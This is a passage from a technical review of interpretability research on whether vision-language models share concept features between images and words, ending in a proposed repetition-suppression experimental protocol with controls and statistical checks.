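| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 1.57 → 4.09 | 0.039 → 0.021 |
| OpenCLIP | 4.07 → 16.02 | 0.037 → 0.018 |
| OpenCLIP-L | 8.74 → 16.58 | 0.001 → 0.000 |
| SigLIP | 1.37 → 2.18 | 0.023 → 0.006 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.71 → 1.48 | 0.007 → −0.006 |

The paper reports that the ratio rose more than tenfold across models, but it rose that much only in the smaller CLIP model. In the others, it rose by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9. The ratio is also partly circular, because it measures whether matching pairs activate the same features, and training rewarded the autoencoder for exactly that.

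The removal test is more convincing. In five of the six models, matching images with captions worked almost as well using only the shared features. The researchers also used text to edit image embeddings. For example, they added the shared part of "is not red but blue" to the embedding of a ruby to move it towards a sapphire. Edits restricted to shared features stayed closer to the embeddings of real images than unrestricted ones did, and retrieval on a fashion benchmark did not get worse. Text can therefore change an image's embedding in a sensible way, at least in a space trained for comparing images and text.

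The aligned and ordinary autoencoders explained nearly the same share of the variance, differing by at most 0.022. Yet one suggests that CLIP matches images and captions mainly through shared features, and the other that single-modality features contribute much to the matching. The dog feature a researcher chooses from a dictionary therefore depends partly on how the autoencoder was trained. The study tested only two-encoder models, where suppression can't occur, so it is unclear whether the results extend to decoder models.

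### Image and text directions in Gemma

In the most direct comparison for a decoder model, *Did I See It or Think It?* (November 2026), Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues computed image and text directions for 150 objects in Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers. For the text direction, they gave the model a prompt such as "Tell me about dog", recorded the residual stream at the last token and subtracted the average for 50 other words. For the image direction, they averaged the 256 image tokens of a generated picture of a dog and subtracted the average for all the pictures.

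At layer 13, the text direction nearest to each visual direction was the one for the pictured object's name in only 4% of cases. This share rose to 33% by layer 37 and 67% by layer 53. Chance is 1 in 150, or 0.7%.

The late result is fairly specific, because the list includes dogs, foxes and wolves, and a direction that represented only "animal" would often have matched the wrong word. But the nearest direction may not be close. A cosine of 0.15 with "dog" would count as a match if the cosines with all the other words were below 0.1. Cross-modal decoding in the brain has the same weakness, since a classifier can succeed because of a small common component.

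The comparison could also miss features that images and text share. The text direction comes from the end of a prompt, where the model is about to answer, while the visual direction comes from the middle of an image, so some of the difference between them may reflect their roles in the sequence rather than their modalities. With one picture per concept, the visual direction may also include details of that picture.

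*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) found recognisable alignment much earlier, in the smaller Gemma 3 4B. The researchers synthesised images to match text directions. Even at the first layer, GPT-5 could recognise the intended concept in some of these images. However, many contained the written name or a description instead of the object, so part of the early alignment is between text tokens and pictures of text. The test is also easier to pass, because only one unusual image has to match a text direction, whereas Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues started from ordinary pictures.

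### Moving a direction to the other modality

If an image and a word share a direction for *dog*, adding the text direction to image tokens should make the model describe a dog. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tried this. They changed each selected token's vector h to

h + α‖h‖v

where v is a concept direction of length 1. With α = 0.2, the addition is a fifth as long as the original vector. The model received a plain grey image and a prompt explaining that a researcher might inject a "thought". It had to name the main object in the image, answer whether there was an injected thought, and name the thought.

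| Direction added | Position and layer | α | Concept named as visible | Concept named only as a thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | Image tokens, layer 5 | 0.4 | 62% | 0% |
| Visual | Image tokens, layer 21 | 0.2 | 47% | 0% |
| Text | Image tokens, every layer tested | All tested | 0% | 0% |
| Text | Answer tokens, layer 37 | 0.2 | 23% | 35% |

Text directions worked when injected at the answer but not in the image. When they were injected in the image at high strength, the model reported an injected thought in 50% of trials. Random directions had the same effect in 49%, so the model was responding to a disturbance rather than to the concept.

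The visual directions had a highly specific effect on captions. In a separate test, the researchers added them to photographs that didn't contain the object, and 87% of the resulting captions mentioned it. No caption mentioned the object when they added nothing, a random direction, or a direction for an unrelated object. The effect was not specific when they instead asked whether the object was in the picture: "yes" answers rose only from 7% to 12–19%, and unrelated or random directions had similar effects.

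Text directions failed in the image, which is evidence against full sharing, but the results by layer suggest a narrower interpretation. Visual directions had an effect between layers 5 and 21 but not at layers 29 and 37, because the answer no longer depended on image tokens that late. Text and visual directions are still poorly aligned in the layers where image tokens matter. Two-thirds of them match by layer 53, but by then the match can have little influence on how the model describes the picture.

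Other studies have moved representations between modalities successfully.

- *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied directions from a text autoencoder to selected image tokens, and used them to remove or replace objects in the model's descriptions.
- *Through the LENS* (2026) pushed LLaVA's image tokens towards the centres of groups of activations that came mostly from text. At layer 8, this steered the output about as well as pushing them towards groups that came mostly from images.
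- *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports directions that work for generating both, and tested concepts ranging from emotion and age to size and colour.

The Gemma result therefore doesn't hold for every model and every way of finding a direction. It does show that a text direction can have a strong effect in text and none in an image, even when the model recognises the object in both. (Gemma correctly named 147 of the 150 pictures.)

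### Moving a task from text to images

Luo, Darrell and Bar (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, transferred a task, such as naming a country's capital, rather than a concept. They gave a model five text examples, such as "Greece : Athens", and copied the activation vector at the token just before the next answer, which they call a task vector. They then gave the model a picture that identified another country, with no examples, and inserted the task vector at the corresponding position. When the picture identified France, the model answered "Paris" with the vector and "France" without it.

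The six tasks covered capitals, currencies, the Latin names of animals, the names of their young, and the colours and flavours of foods. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Model | Picture only | Text examples in the prompt | Task vector from text | Task vector from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0% | 18% | 32% | Not tested |
| Mantis-Fuyu | 0% | 9% | 31% | 20% |
| Idefics2 | 1% | 18% | 51% | 31% |

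Always giving the most common answer from the examples would score 14%. The researchers chose the layer using separate test items, so that choice doesn't explain the gains. Not every task benefited. When naming young animals, LLaVA scored 18% with the vector, no better than always giving the most common answer.

Vectors taken from the language models before any training on images worked slightly better still, at 37% in LLaVA and 52% in Idefics2. So a function that the model learned from text can also operate on a picture of France. This is indirect evidence that the picture and the word "France" are represented similarly by the time the model answers.

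But at the layer where task vectors grouped by task, the image and text tokens that supplied the examples still grouped by modality. The picture and the word might have separate representations through most of the network and share one only at the final token. In that case, a researcher would find a shared representation at the final token but not by comparing image tokens with word tokens. And since the same task vector applies to France and Greece, it doesn't show that either country has its own feature shared by images and text.

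### What counts as an effect on the concept?

Many interventions use only images to find a direction, then check whether the model's text output changes. Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, used 100 pairs of images per concept, one with the concept and one without. They averaged the difference in activations within pairs and added it to the activations of six models. At the best layer, the output named the concept in 59% of tests for objects, 75% for emotions, 26% for visual styles and 25% for abstract concepts such as justice.

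These figures are higher for the best layer alone, especially for objects, where nearly all the effect was in a few layers. An intervention in other layers could fail even if the direction was right. When Deng and colleagues subtracted a direction instead, the model named the concept less often, but internal activations related to the concept rose. The concept would have seemed to be gone if they had checked only the output.

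Like the random directions in Gemma, the strength of an intervention can cause false positives. Savietto and colleagues avoided choosing a strength by swapping directions. If a token had a projection of 4 on *red*, they subtracted 4 along *red* and added 4 along *blue*, so the new feature was as strong as the old one.

Even a well-controlled intervention may show only that a direction promotes a word. If adding a direction for *dog* makes a model output "dog", the direction could be a concept feature, or it could just raise the probability of the token "dog". Indirect questions can distinguish the two. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) describes a model that inferred from motion blur that a taxi was moving. After the researchers removed the direction for *blurry* from the taxi's representation, the model described the taxi as having stopped. The direction affected an inference about the scene,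 which would not happen if it only promoted or suppressed the word "blurry". A similar test for *dog* could change the dog direction in an image token and ask whether the animal in the picture is likely to bark.

#### Removing shared units

Removing units can show that a model needs them, but not necessarily that it needs them for a concept. In *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a text model for mathematics, with the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Their "neurons" are rows or columns of weight matrices, including those that compute attention keys. They counted a neuron as active if removing it changed the output enough on every test problem. Of the 6,312 neurons active in at least one model, 4,703 (74.5%) were active in both.

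Removing the shared neurons reduced accuracy on a visual mathematics test to 0 in three vision-language models. Removing the same number of random neurons from the same layers and kinds of matrix did much less damage. The random control is weak, though, because the researchers selected the shared neurons for being ones the output depended on in every problem. Removing them should therefore do more damage than removing random ones, whatever they represent. A better control would remove neurons that matter just as much to one model but aren't shared. An accuracy of 0 also suggests that the models stopped giving usable answers, since they could have guessed some of the test's multiple-choice answers correctly.

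The overlap may exist largely because both Qwen models began as versions of the same language model. The study shows that training on images preserves much of the mechanism for solving problems, but it doesn't test whether any neuron represents the same concept in a picture and a word.

### Colours and colour words

Evidence for partial sharing also comes from the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that may spell a different colour. Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, gave models images of two coloured words and asked for the ink colours. To find features for the colour red in InternVL 3.5 4B, Hu compared images whose first word was in red ink with baseline images that contained neither red ink nor the word "RED". To find features for the word "RED", Hu compared images whose first word was "RED" in another colour with the same baseline. Hu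 then grouped features that tended to be active together.

The colour features were in layers 8–11 and 19–33, and the word features were in layers 3–15 and 19–33. The two groups shared some but not all of their features in both the early and late layers. The word group was larger in the early layers, and the colour group was larger in the late ones. Researchers would have reported a red concept if they had looked only for shared features, or two separate representations if they had looked only for differences.

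The overlap is again between two kinds of image, since the word "RED" never appears as text input. But the features came from a tool trained on the underlying language model, Qwen 3 4B, and the texts that most strongly activate them mainly mention the corresponding colour. The features are therefore better linked to real text than the CLIP units are, although image training changed the model's weights after the tool was trained.

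The late overlap may also reflect the answer the model is preparing. When the ink was red, the correct response was "red", so features that prepare the model to write "red" would count as colour features. When the word was "RED", the model may have prepared the same answer without giving it. Hu found that removing one group of features raised the error rate from 17.5% to 59.2% when a mismatched word followed a matched one. But those features responded to conflict between word and ink, not to a colour, so the result doesn't show that the model uses the shared red features.

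*Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) uses the same task to edit colours and words in CLIP. It subtracts the average embedding for one concept, adds the average for another, and counts the edit as successful if the result is closer to the new concept's text than to the old one's. This tests an effect across modalities, but it compares the result with only two concepts. An edit from red to blue could succeed by making the embedding less red, even if a third colour matched it better than blue.

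### What would suppression add?

Direct tests are better than suppression at showing which units respond to both images and text, and what happens when those units are changed. But most direct tests run the picture and the word separately, or put the model into a state that ordinary input may never produce. Suppression measures whether an ordinary picture changes the response to a later word, which may not happen even if the picture and word share a direction.

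Injecting a concept's text direction into Gemma led the model to name the concept as a thought in 34.7% of trials with a grey image, but in only 2.7% when the image showed an unrelated object. When the image showed the same object, the model named it as both visible and a thought in about 1% of trials. A picture of the same concept appears to suppress the response almost completely compared with a grey image, but makes little difference compared with an unrelated picture.

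Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues then replaced the image tokens with those of a grey image, starting at different layers. Replacing them from layer 5 or 15 brought the rate back to about 33%, while replacing them from layer 25 or later left it at 2.7% or less, so the picture had its effect between layers 15 and 25. Measuring suppression at the answer would have shown that the picture mattered, but not which layers it acted in or that an unrelated picture would have nearly the same effect.

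## How could a suppression experiment on a vision-language model be made informative?

A suppression experiment would be more informative if researchers ruled out other causes of suppression one at a time, then intervened in the model to test the candidate feature directly. The proposed protocol below uses a decoder model, because a picture can't affect a later word in a two-encoder model. Most of its parts come from published experiments, though nobody appears to have combined them.

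### The trials

Each trial is a separate sequence containing a photograph, a fixed phrase such as "The next word is", and the word "dog". The researcher records the activations at "dog". In a model with a causal mask, later tokens can't change those activations, so a question about dogs can follow without affecting the measurement.

| First item → second item | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Dog picture → "dog" | The cross-modal repeat |
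| Different dog picture → "dog" | Whether the effect depends on details of one photograph, such as the breed or background |
| Cat picture → "dog" | Whether a similar animal is enough (category similarity) |
| Lead picture → "dog" | Whether something that accompanies dogs is enough (association) |
| Car picture → "dog" | The baseline, an unrelated picture |
| Plain grey image → "dog" | Whether any picture of an object has an effect (general context) |
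| "dog" or "car" → dog picture | Whether the effect also occurs in the reverse order |
| Dog picture → the same picture, or a different dog | How much perceptual overlap adds |
| "dog" or "car" → "dog" | The effect of repeating the written form |

Cats are similar to dogs, but people also mention the two together, so a cat picture can't fully separate the effects of category and association. A wolf picture would separate them better. The picture of the dog lead must not include a dog.

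Attention may also copy some of a picture's content to whatever word comes next. To measure this, the researcher can show "spoon" after the dog picture and after the car picture. Suppose the projection on the dog direction at "dog" is 10 after the car picture and 9 after the dog picture, while at "spoon" it is 0 after the car picture and 2 after the dog picture. The suppression index for "dog" is only 0.1, but if the dog picture adds 2 at "dog" as it does at "spoon", something else has lowered the projection at "dog" by 3. If the projection at "spoon" had instead been 1 lower after the dog picture than after the car picture, the drop at "dog" would probably not be due to repetition.

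### Matching the contexts

The photographs should all be the same size and produce the same number of tokens, and the target word should be a single token in the same position. Position can reverse the effect of repetition. In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) began prompts with up to 30 copies of a word and measured the probability that the model would produce it again. Immediately after the copies, the probability rose with their number and then levelled off. In a new sentence after the same copies, the probability rose and then fell. In Qwen2.5-14B, for example, the probability in the new sentence averaged 0.223 after three copies and 0.065 after 30. A suppression experiment should therefore test several distances between the picture and the word, and run every condition at each distance.

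Wang also replaced the 30 copies with other text in four models. Random words of the same total length, or 30 copies of "table", reduced the target's probability to below 0.001. Words related in meaning to the target gave 0.012–0.031, compared with 0.042–0.260 for copies of the target itself. Related words can produce part of an effect that looks like repetition, so the cat and lead pictures are necessary.

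The photographs shouldn't contain writing, including watermarks and name tags, because a picture of the word "dog" would repeat the word's form. Names are harder to exclude, since the model may represent the name of anything it sees. One control shows a picture of a baseball bat before the sentence "Asleep in the cave hung a bat", which repeats the name but not the concept. Another shows a picture of a dog before the French word "chien", which repeats the concept but not the English name.

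Researchers can calculate a word's surprisal exactly for a model, which they can't do for a person. They could try many phrases and keep those in which "dog" is about equally surprising after a picture of a dog and after a picture of a car. But this may select phrases for which the picture has little influence of any kind, so they should also report the results for all the phrases.

### Crossing repetition with predictability

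A repeated item is usually also predictable, for language models as for people. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) reports that neurons in its language model, BDH-GPU, were less active when input was predictable. In one layer, 4.0–7.5% of neurons were active while the model memorised a new word, and about 2.5% were active while the word repeated. Either repetition or predictability could explain the difference.

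*Repetition suppression to objects is modulated by stimulus-specific expectations* (Utzerath, St. John-Saaltink and colleagues, 2017) separated repetition from expectation in people. Two of its four drawings had a 75% chance of repeating, and the other two had a 75% chance of being followed by a particular different drawing. Some repeats were therefore unexpected, and some changes were expected.

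A researcher could do the same with two fine-tuned copies of a model. In the "matching" copy's training data, dog pictures come before "dog" 75% of the time and "car" 25% of the time, and car pictures come before "car" 75% of the time and "dog" 25% of the time. The "mismatching" copy's data swaps these percentages. Each picture and each word appears equally often in both datasets. If the copies learn the probabilities accurately, a likely word has a surprisal of 0.42 bits and an unlikely one has 2 bits, whether or not it is a repeat.

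Here are some made-up responses to "dog".

| Picture before "dog" | "dog" is likely (75%) | "dog" is unlikely (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 6 (matching copy) | 9 (mismatching copy) |
| Car | 7 (mismatching copy) | 10 (matching copy) |

Repetition lowers the response by 1 in both columns, and predictability lowers it by 3 in both rows. A researcher who tested only the matching copy would compare 6 with 10 and find a drop of 4. In the mismatching copy, the researcher would compare 9 with 7, which looks like enhancement.

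Utzerath and colleagues explain that experiments varying only the overall rate of repetition have this problem. Such experiments had found more suppression when repeats were common, but when expectation was controlled for each object, an object-selective area of the brain showed more suppression for unexpected items. In *Unsuppressible Repetition Suppression and exemplar-specific Expectation Suppression in the Fusiform Face Area*, responses to a repeated face fell even though a specific different face was three times as likely to appear.

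Fine-tuning changes the model and teaches it an association between car pictures and "dog", so researchers should run the main trials on the original model and use the fine-tuned copies to estimate how much of the drop could be due to prediction. They should also check that the dog direction still works in each copy.

### What to measure

At every layer, the researcher should record each unit's activation before and after normalisation, the projection onto a dog direction, and the norm of the whole vector. *Prediction error and repetition suppression have distinct effects on neural representations* (Tang, Smout and colleagues, 2018) shows why the total response isn't enough. In that study, 15 people saw pairs of striped patterns during EEG recording. Repetition reduced the overall response without changing how much information the recordings carried about the angle of the stripes, while surprise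 increased that information.

The dog direction should be estimated from separate data, once from pictures and once from text. *Same Concept, Different Directions* found an average cosine of about 0.49 (an angle of about 61°) between image and text features for 65 kinds of object in the shared space of a two-encoder model. Using only the text direction could therefore miss much of what a picture contributes.

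Comparisons should stay within a layer, because scale changes with depth. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that the concept vectors they extracted from Gemma-3-27B grew about twentyfold in length between layers 21 and 41.

#### Features that respond to any match

Some features respond to the repetition of any concept, like those that *Qwen-Scope* (2026) found rising sharply when a model gets stuck in a loop. Researchers can identify such a feature by checking whether its activation changes as much when the word "car" follows a picture of a car as when the word "dog" follows a picture of a dog.

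Linking a word to an object in the picture can also change activations. In *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding*, Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi showed LLaVA-OneVision-7B two coloured shapes and told it which letter each contained. Using a separate set of shapes and colours, they estimated the vectors that linked objects to text. When they swapped the two objects' vectors, the rate at which the model gave its original answer fell from 100% to 0% for one object and 5% for the other. Random vectors of the same size had no effect. The word "dog" may acquire such a link after a picture of a dog but not after a picture of a car.

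#### Concepts as the sample

Suppose an experiment has 100 concepts with 20 photographs each. That makes 2,000 repeats, but only 100 concepts, and a claim about concepts in general needs statistics based on the 100. (For a claim about the dog feature alone, the sample would be the dog photographs and phrases.)

Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017) found in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* that ignoring differences between stimuli had inflated test statistics by 50–200% in most of the datasets they studied. Adding participants doesn't solve the problem. In simulations with 64 participants, 16 stimuli and moderate differences between stimuli, accounting for those differences reduced standardised effects by 67% on average. A model counts as only one participant, so the experiment also needs to be repeated on several models.

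Testing all 352,256 units in LLaVA-1.5 7B's multilayer perceptrons creates another problem, because about 17,600 would pass a test at p < .05 by chance. Researchers can control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the units they select. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) does this by giving each feature a synthetic counterpart with no link to the task and selecting features that clearly outperform their counterparts. The study selected 129 features with the rate limited to 10%, so we should expect at most about 13 false positives among them.

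It is also better to choose the candidates and the layer using one set of concepts and test them on another. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used 50 concepts to choose a layer and strength for their injections. At those settings, Gemma correctly identified 38% of the injected concepts from that set, compared with 33% of the 100 concepts they had held back.

### Blocking attention to the first item

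If the picture causes the drop, the drop should change when the word can't attend to the picture. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) blocked attention to the picture in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* by masking the image tokens, just as the causal mask hides later tokens.

Information about the picture can reach the word indirectly, through the phrase between them. In *What's in the Image?* (2024), a model that couldn't attend to the image while generating its answer still scored 0.4 out of 1, because the prompt tokens already contained information about the image. It failed completely when the prompt tokens couldn't attend to the image.

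Blocking both routes in every layer would make the response to "dog" identical after any picture of the same size. The suppression index would have to be 0, so the test could only reveal a mistake in the code. More selective blocks are more informative:

- Block only the image tokens that cover the dog, and compare the result with blocking equally many background tokens.
- Block a few layers at a time. In LLaVA models, Zhang and colleagues found that general information about the image reached the question in the lower layers, and information about specific objects followed in the middle layers.
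- Keep the attention weights from the car trial but use the values from the dog picture, then do the reverse. If only the weights matter, the dog picture lowered the response by drawing attention away from other tokens.

### Changing the candidate feature

The second intervention tests whether the model uses the feature to answer questions about dogs. For a candidate direction v of length 1 and an activation vector h, the researcher can replace h with

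h′ = h − (h · v − m)v

where m is the average projection for other concepts. If "dog" has a projection of 7 and other words average 4, the new projection is 4 and the rest of the vector stays the same.

The choice of replacement activations can change the result. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits, subnetworks proposed as explanations of a behaviour. A standard score sometimes ranked the circuit that reproduced the model's answers less well above the other. On a year-comparison task, this happened in 4.4% of pairs when they replaced activations in the rest of the network with activations from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they used zeros. A result that appears only with zeros may therefore be an artefact, so researchers should also try averages and activations from other trials.

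The questions should depend on the concept without asking for its name. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) replaced the components for Ireland with those for Tunisia in Qwen3-VL-8B, and the same directions could change answers about the country's capital, currency and three-letter code. Replacing *dog* with *cat* should likewise change the model's answers about the animal's sound from "bark" to "meow" and about its young from "puppy" to "kitten". This should happen with both pictures and words, and answers about spoons shouldn't change.

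*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) suggests three further checks: whether removing a direction impairs only the relevant tasks, whether removing other directions has the same effect, and whether the effect depends on the layer. The layer matters especially for images. *Line of Sight* found that setting all image tokens to zero after layer 12 of LLaVA-NeXT hardly affected the coherence of the model's descriptions, so changing a dog feature in those tokens at layer 20 would probably do nothing, even if the feature were shared.

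A direction should also work in its own modality before researchers test it in the other. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* followed this rule and found that a direction for camera height changed generated images but affected text only when the model had to choose between given options. An open-ended question might have missed the effect on text. When removing a component doesn't change the model's answer, the result is also hard to interpret because other components can support the same answer, as *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* found for most of its simpler questions.

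### Testing the protocol on known networks

Researchers should find out how often the protocol gives the wrong answer before applying it to a large model. They could build small networks that receive "picture" tokens and "word" tokens for a few dozen invented concepts. Half the networks would use the same unit for a concept's picture and word tokens, and the other half would use separate units. Within each half, the first item could reduce, increase or have no effect on the response to the second. This gives six kinds of network, including the three constructed earlier.

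Suppose the researchers build 100 networks with shared units and 100 without, and the suppression test indicates sharing in 30 of the first group and 5 of the second. The false positive rate is 5%, and the false negative rate is 70%. If the probability of sharing was 50% before the test, a positive result raises it to 30/35, or about 86%, while a negative result lowers it only to 70/165, or about 42%.

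A single accuracy figure would hide this difference. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports the two kinds of error separately for three methods of finding connections, tested on 16 small transformers with known circuits. Missed connections made up 72–81% of the errors, depending on the method.

The error rates also depend on which networks the researchers build. If most of the shared networks increase the response to a repeat, the test will miss most of them, so the researchers should report the rates for each of the six kinds. They should set the threshold for suppression on different networks from the ones they use to evaluate it. They should also check how well the interventions identify shared units without the suppression data. If they do just as well, suppression adds nothing. Bad results on small networks would be a strong reason to stop,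 but good results wouldn't guarantee that the test works on a large model, where features overlap and one concept may occupy several directions.

### Interpreting the results

| Response to "dog" | Effect of changing the candidate feature | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls most after dog pictures, even with predictability controlled | Changes answers about dogs in pictures and words | A shared dog feature, and a connection that reduces its response |
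| Falls most after dog pictures, even with predictability controlled | Changes answers in one modality only | Separate features with a connection between them |
| Falls as much after cats and wolves | Changes answers about those animals too | A feature for a broader category |
| Falls as much after a lead | Changes answers about dogs in one modality at most | A learned association |
| Falls only when "dog" is predictable | Changes answers in one modality at most | Prediction |
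| Falls equally after dogs and cars, compared with a grey image | Doesn't change answers about dogs | General context, such as competition for attention |
| Falls, as it does for every other matching word | Doesn't change answers about dogs | A feature for matches or repetition |
| Rises or stays the same | Changes answers about dogs in pictures and words | A shared dog feature without a suppressive connection |
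| Stays the same | Has no effect in at least one modality | No good evidence of a shared feature |

An intervention that works in both modalities is evidence for a shared feature, whether the response falls, rises or stays the same. Real results may also combine the outcomes in several rows. For example, a dog lead could produce half as much suppression as a dog, which would suggest that association explains part of the effect.

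### Where suppression could still help

Suppression takes little compute to screen units. Running 100 repeats and 100 controls takes 200 runs and gives an index for every unit, while removing each of LLaVA's units in turn on 100 trials would take about 35 million runs. But checking which units respond to both pictures and words takes just as little compute and is a more direct way to look for sharing. Suppression is more useful for finding units whose response to a word depends on an earlier picture.

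The screening would probably miss some units. Sapountzis and colleagues compared fMRI adaptation with pattern classification in three people. The two methods gave highly correlated estimates of how selective each visual area was for the angle of stripes, but classification was better at detecting small differences in angle.

Suppression could also help researchers study how a model uses context. They could measure how a dog picture's effect on the response to the word "dog" changes when 1,000 tokens of unrelated text or five other pictures separate the two, and find the layers in which the effect begins. These measurements would be useful even if the picture and the word didn't share a feature.

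Some of this can be done without access to a model's activations, as long as its output probabilities are available. *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming* (2020) measured priming in a language model as the surprisal of a word after an unrelated prime minus its surprisal after a related one. With pictures as primes, the same measure would show how much more a related picture helps the model predict the word than an unrelated one does, but it couldn't identify the units responsible.
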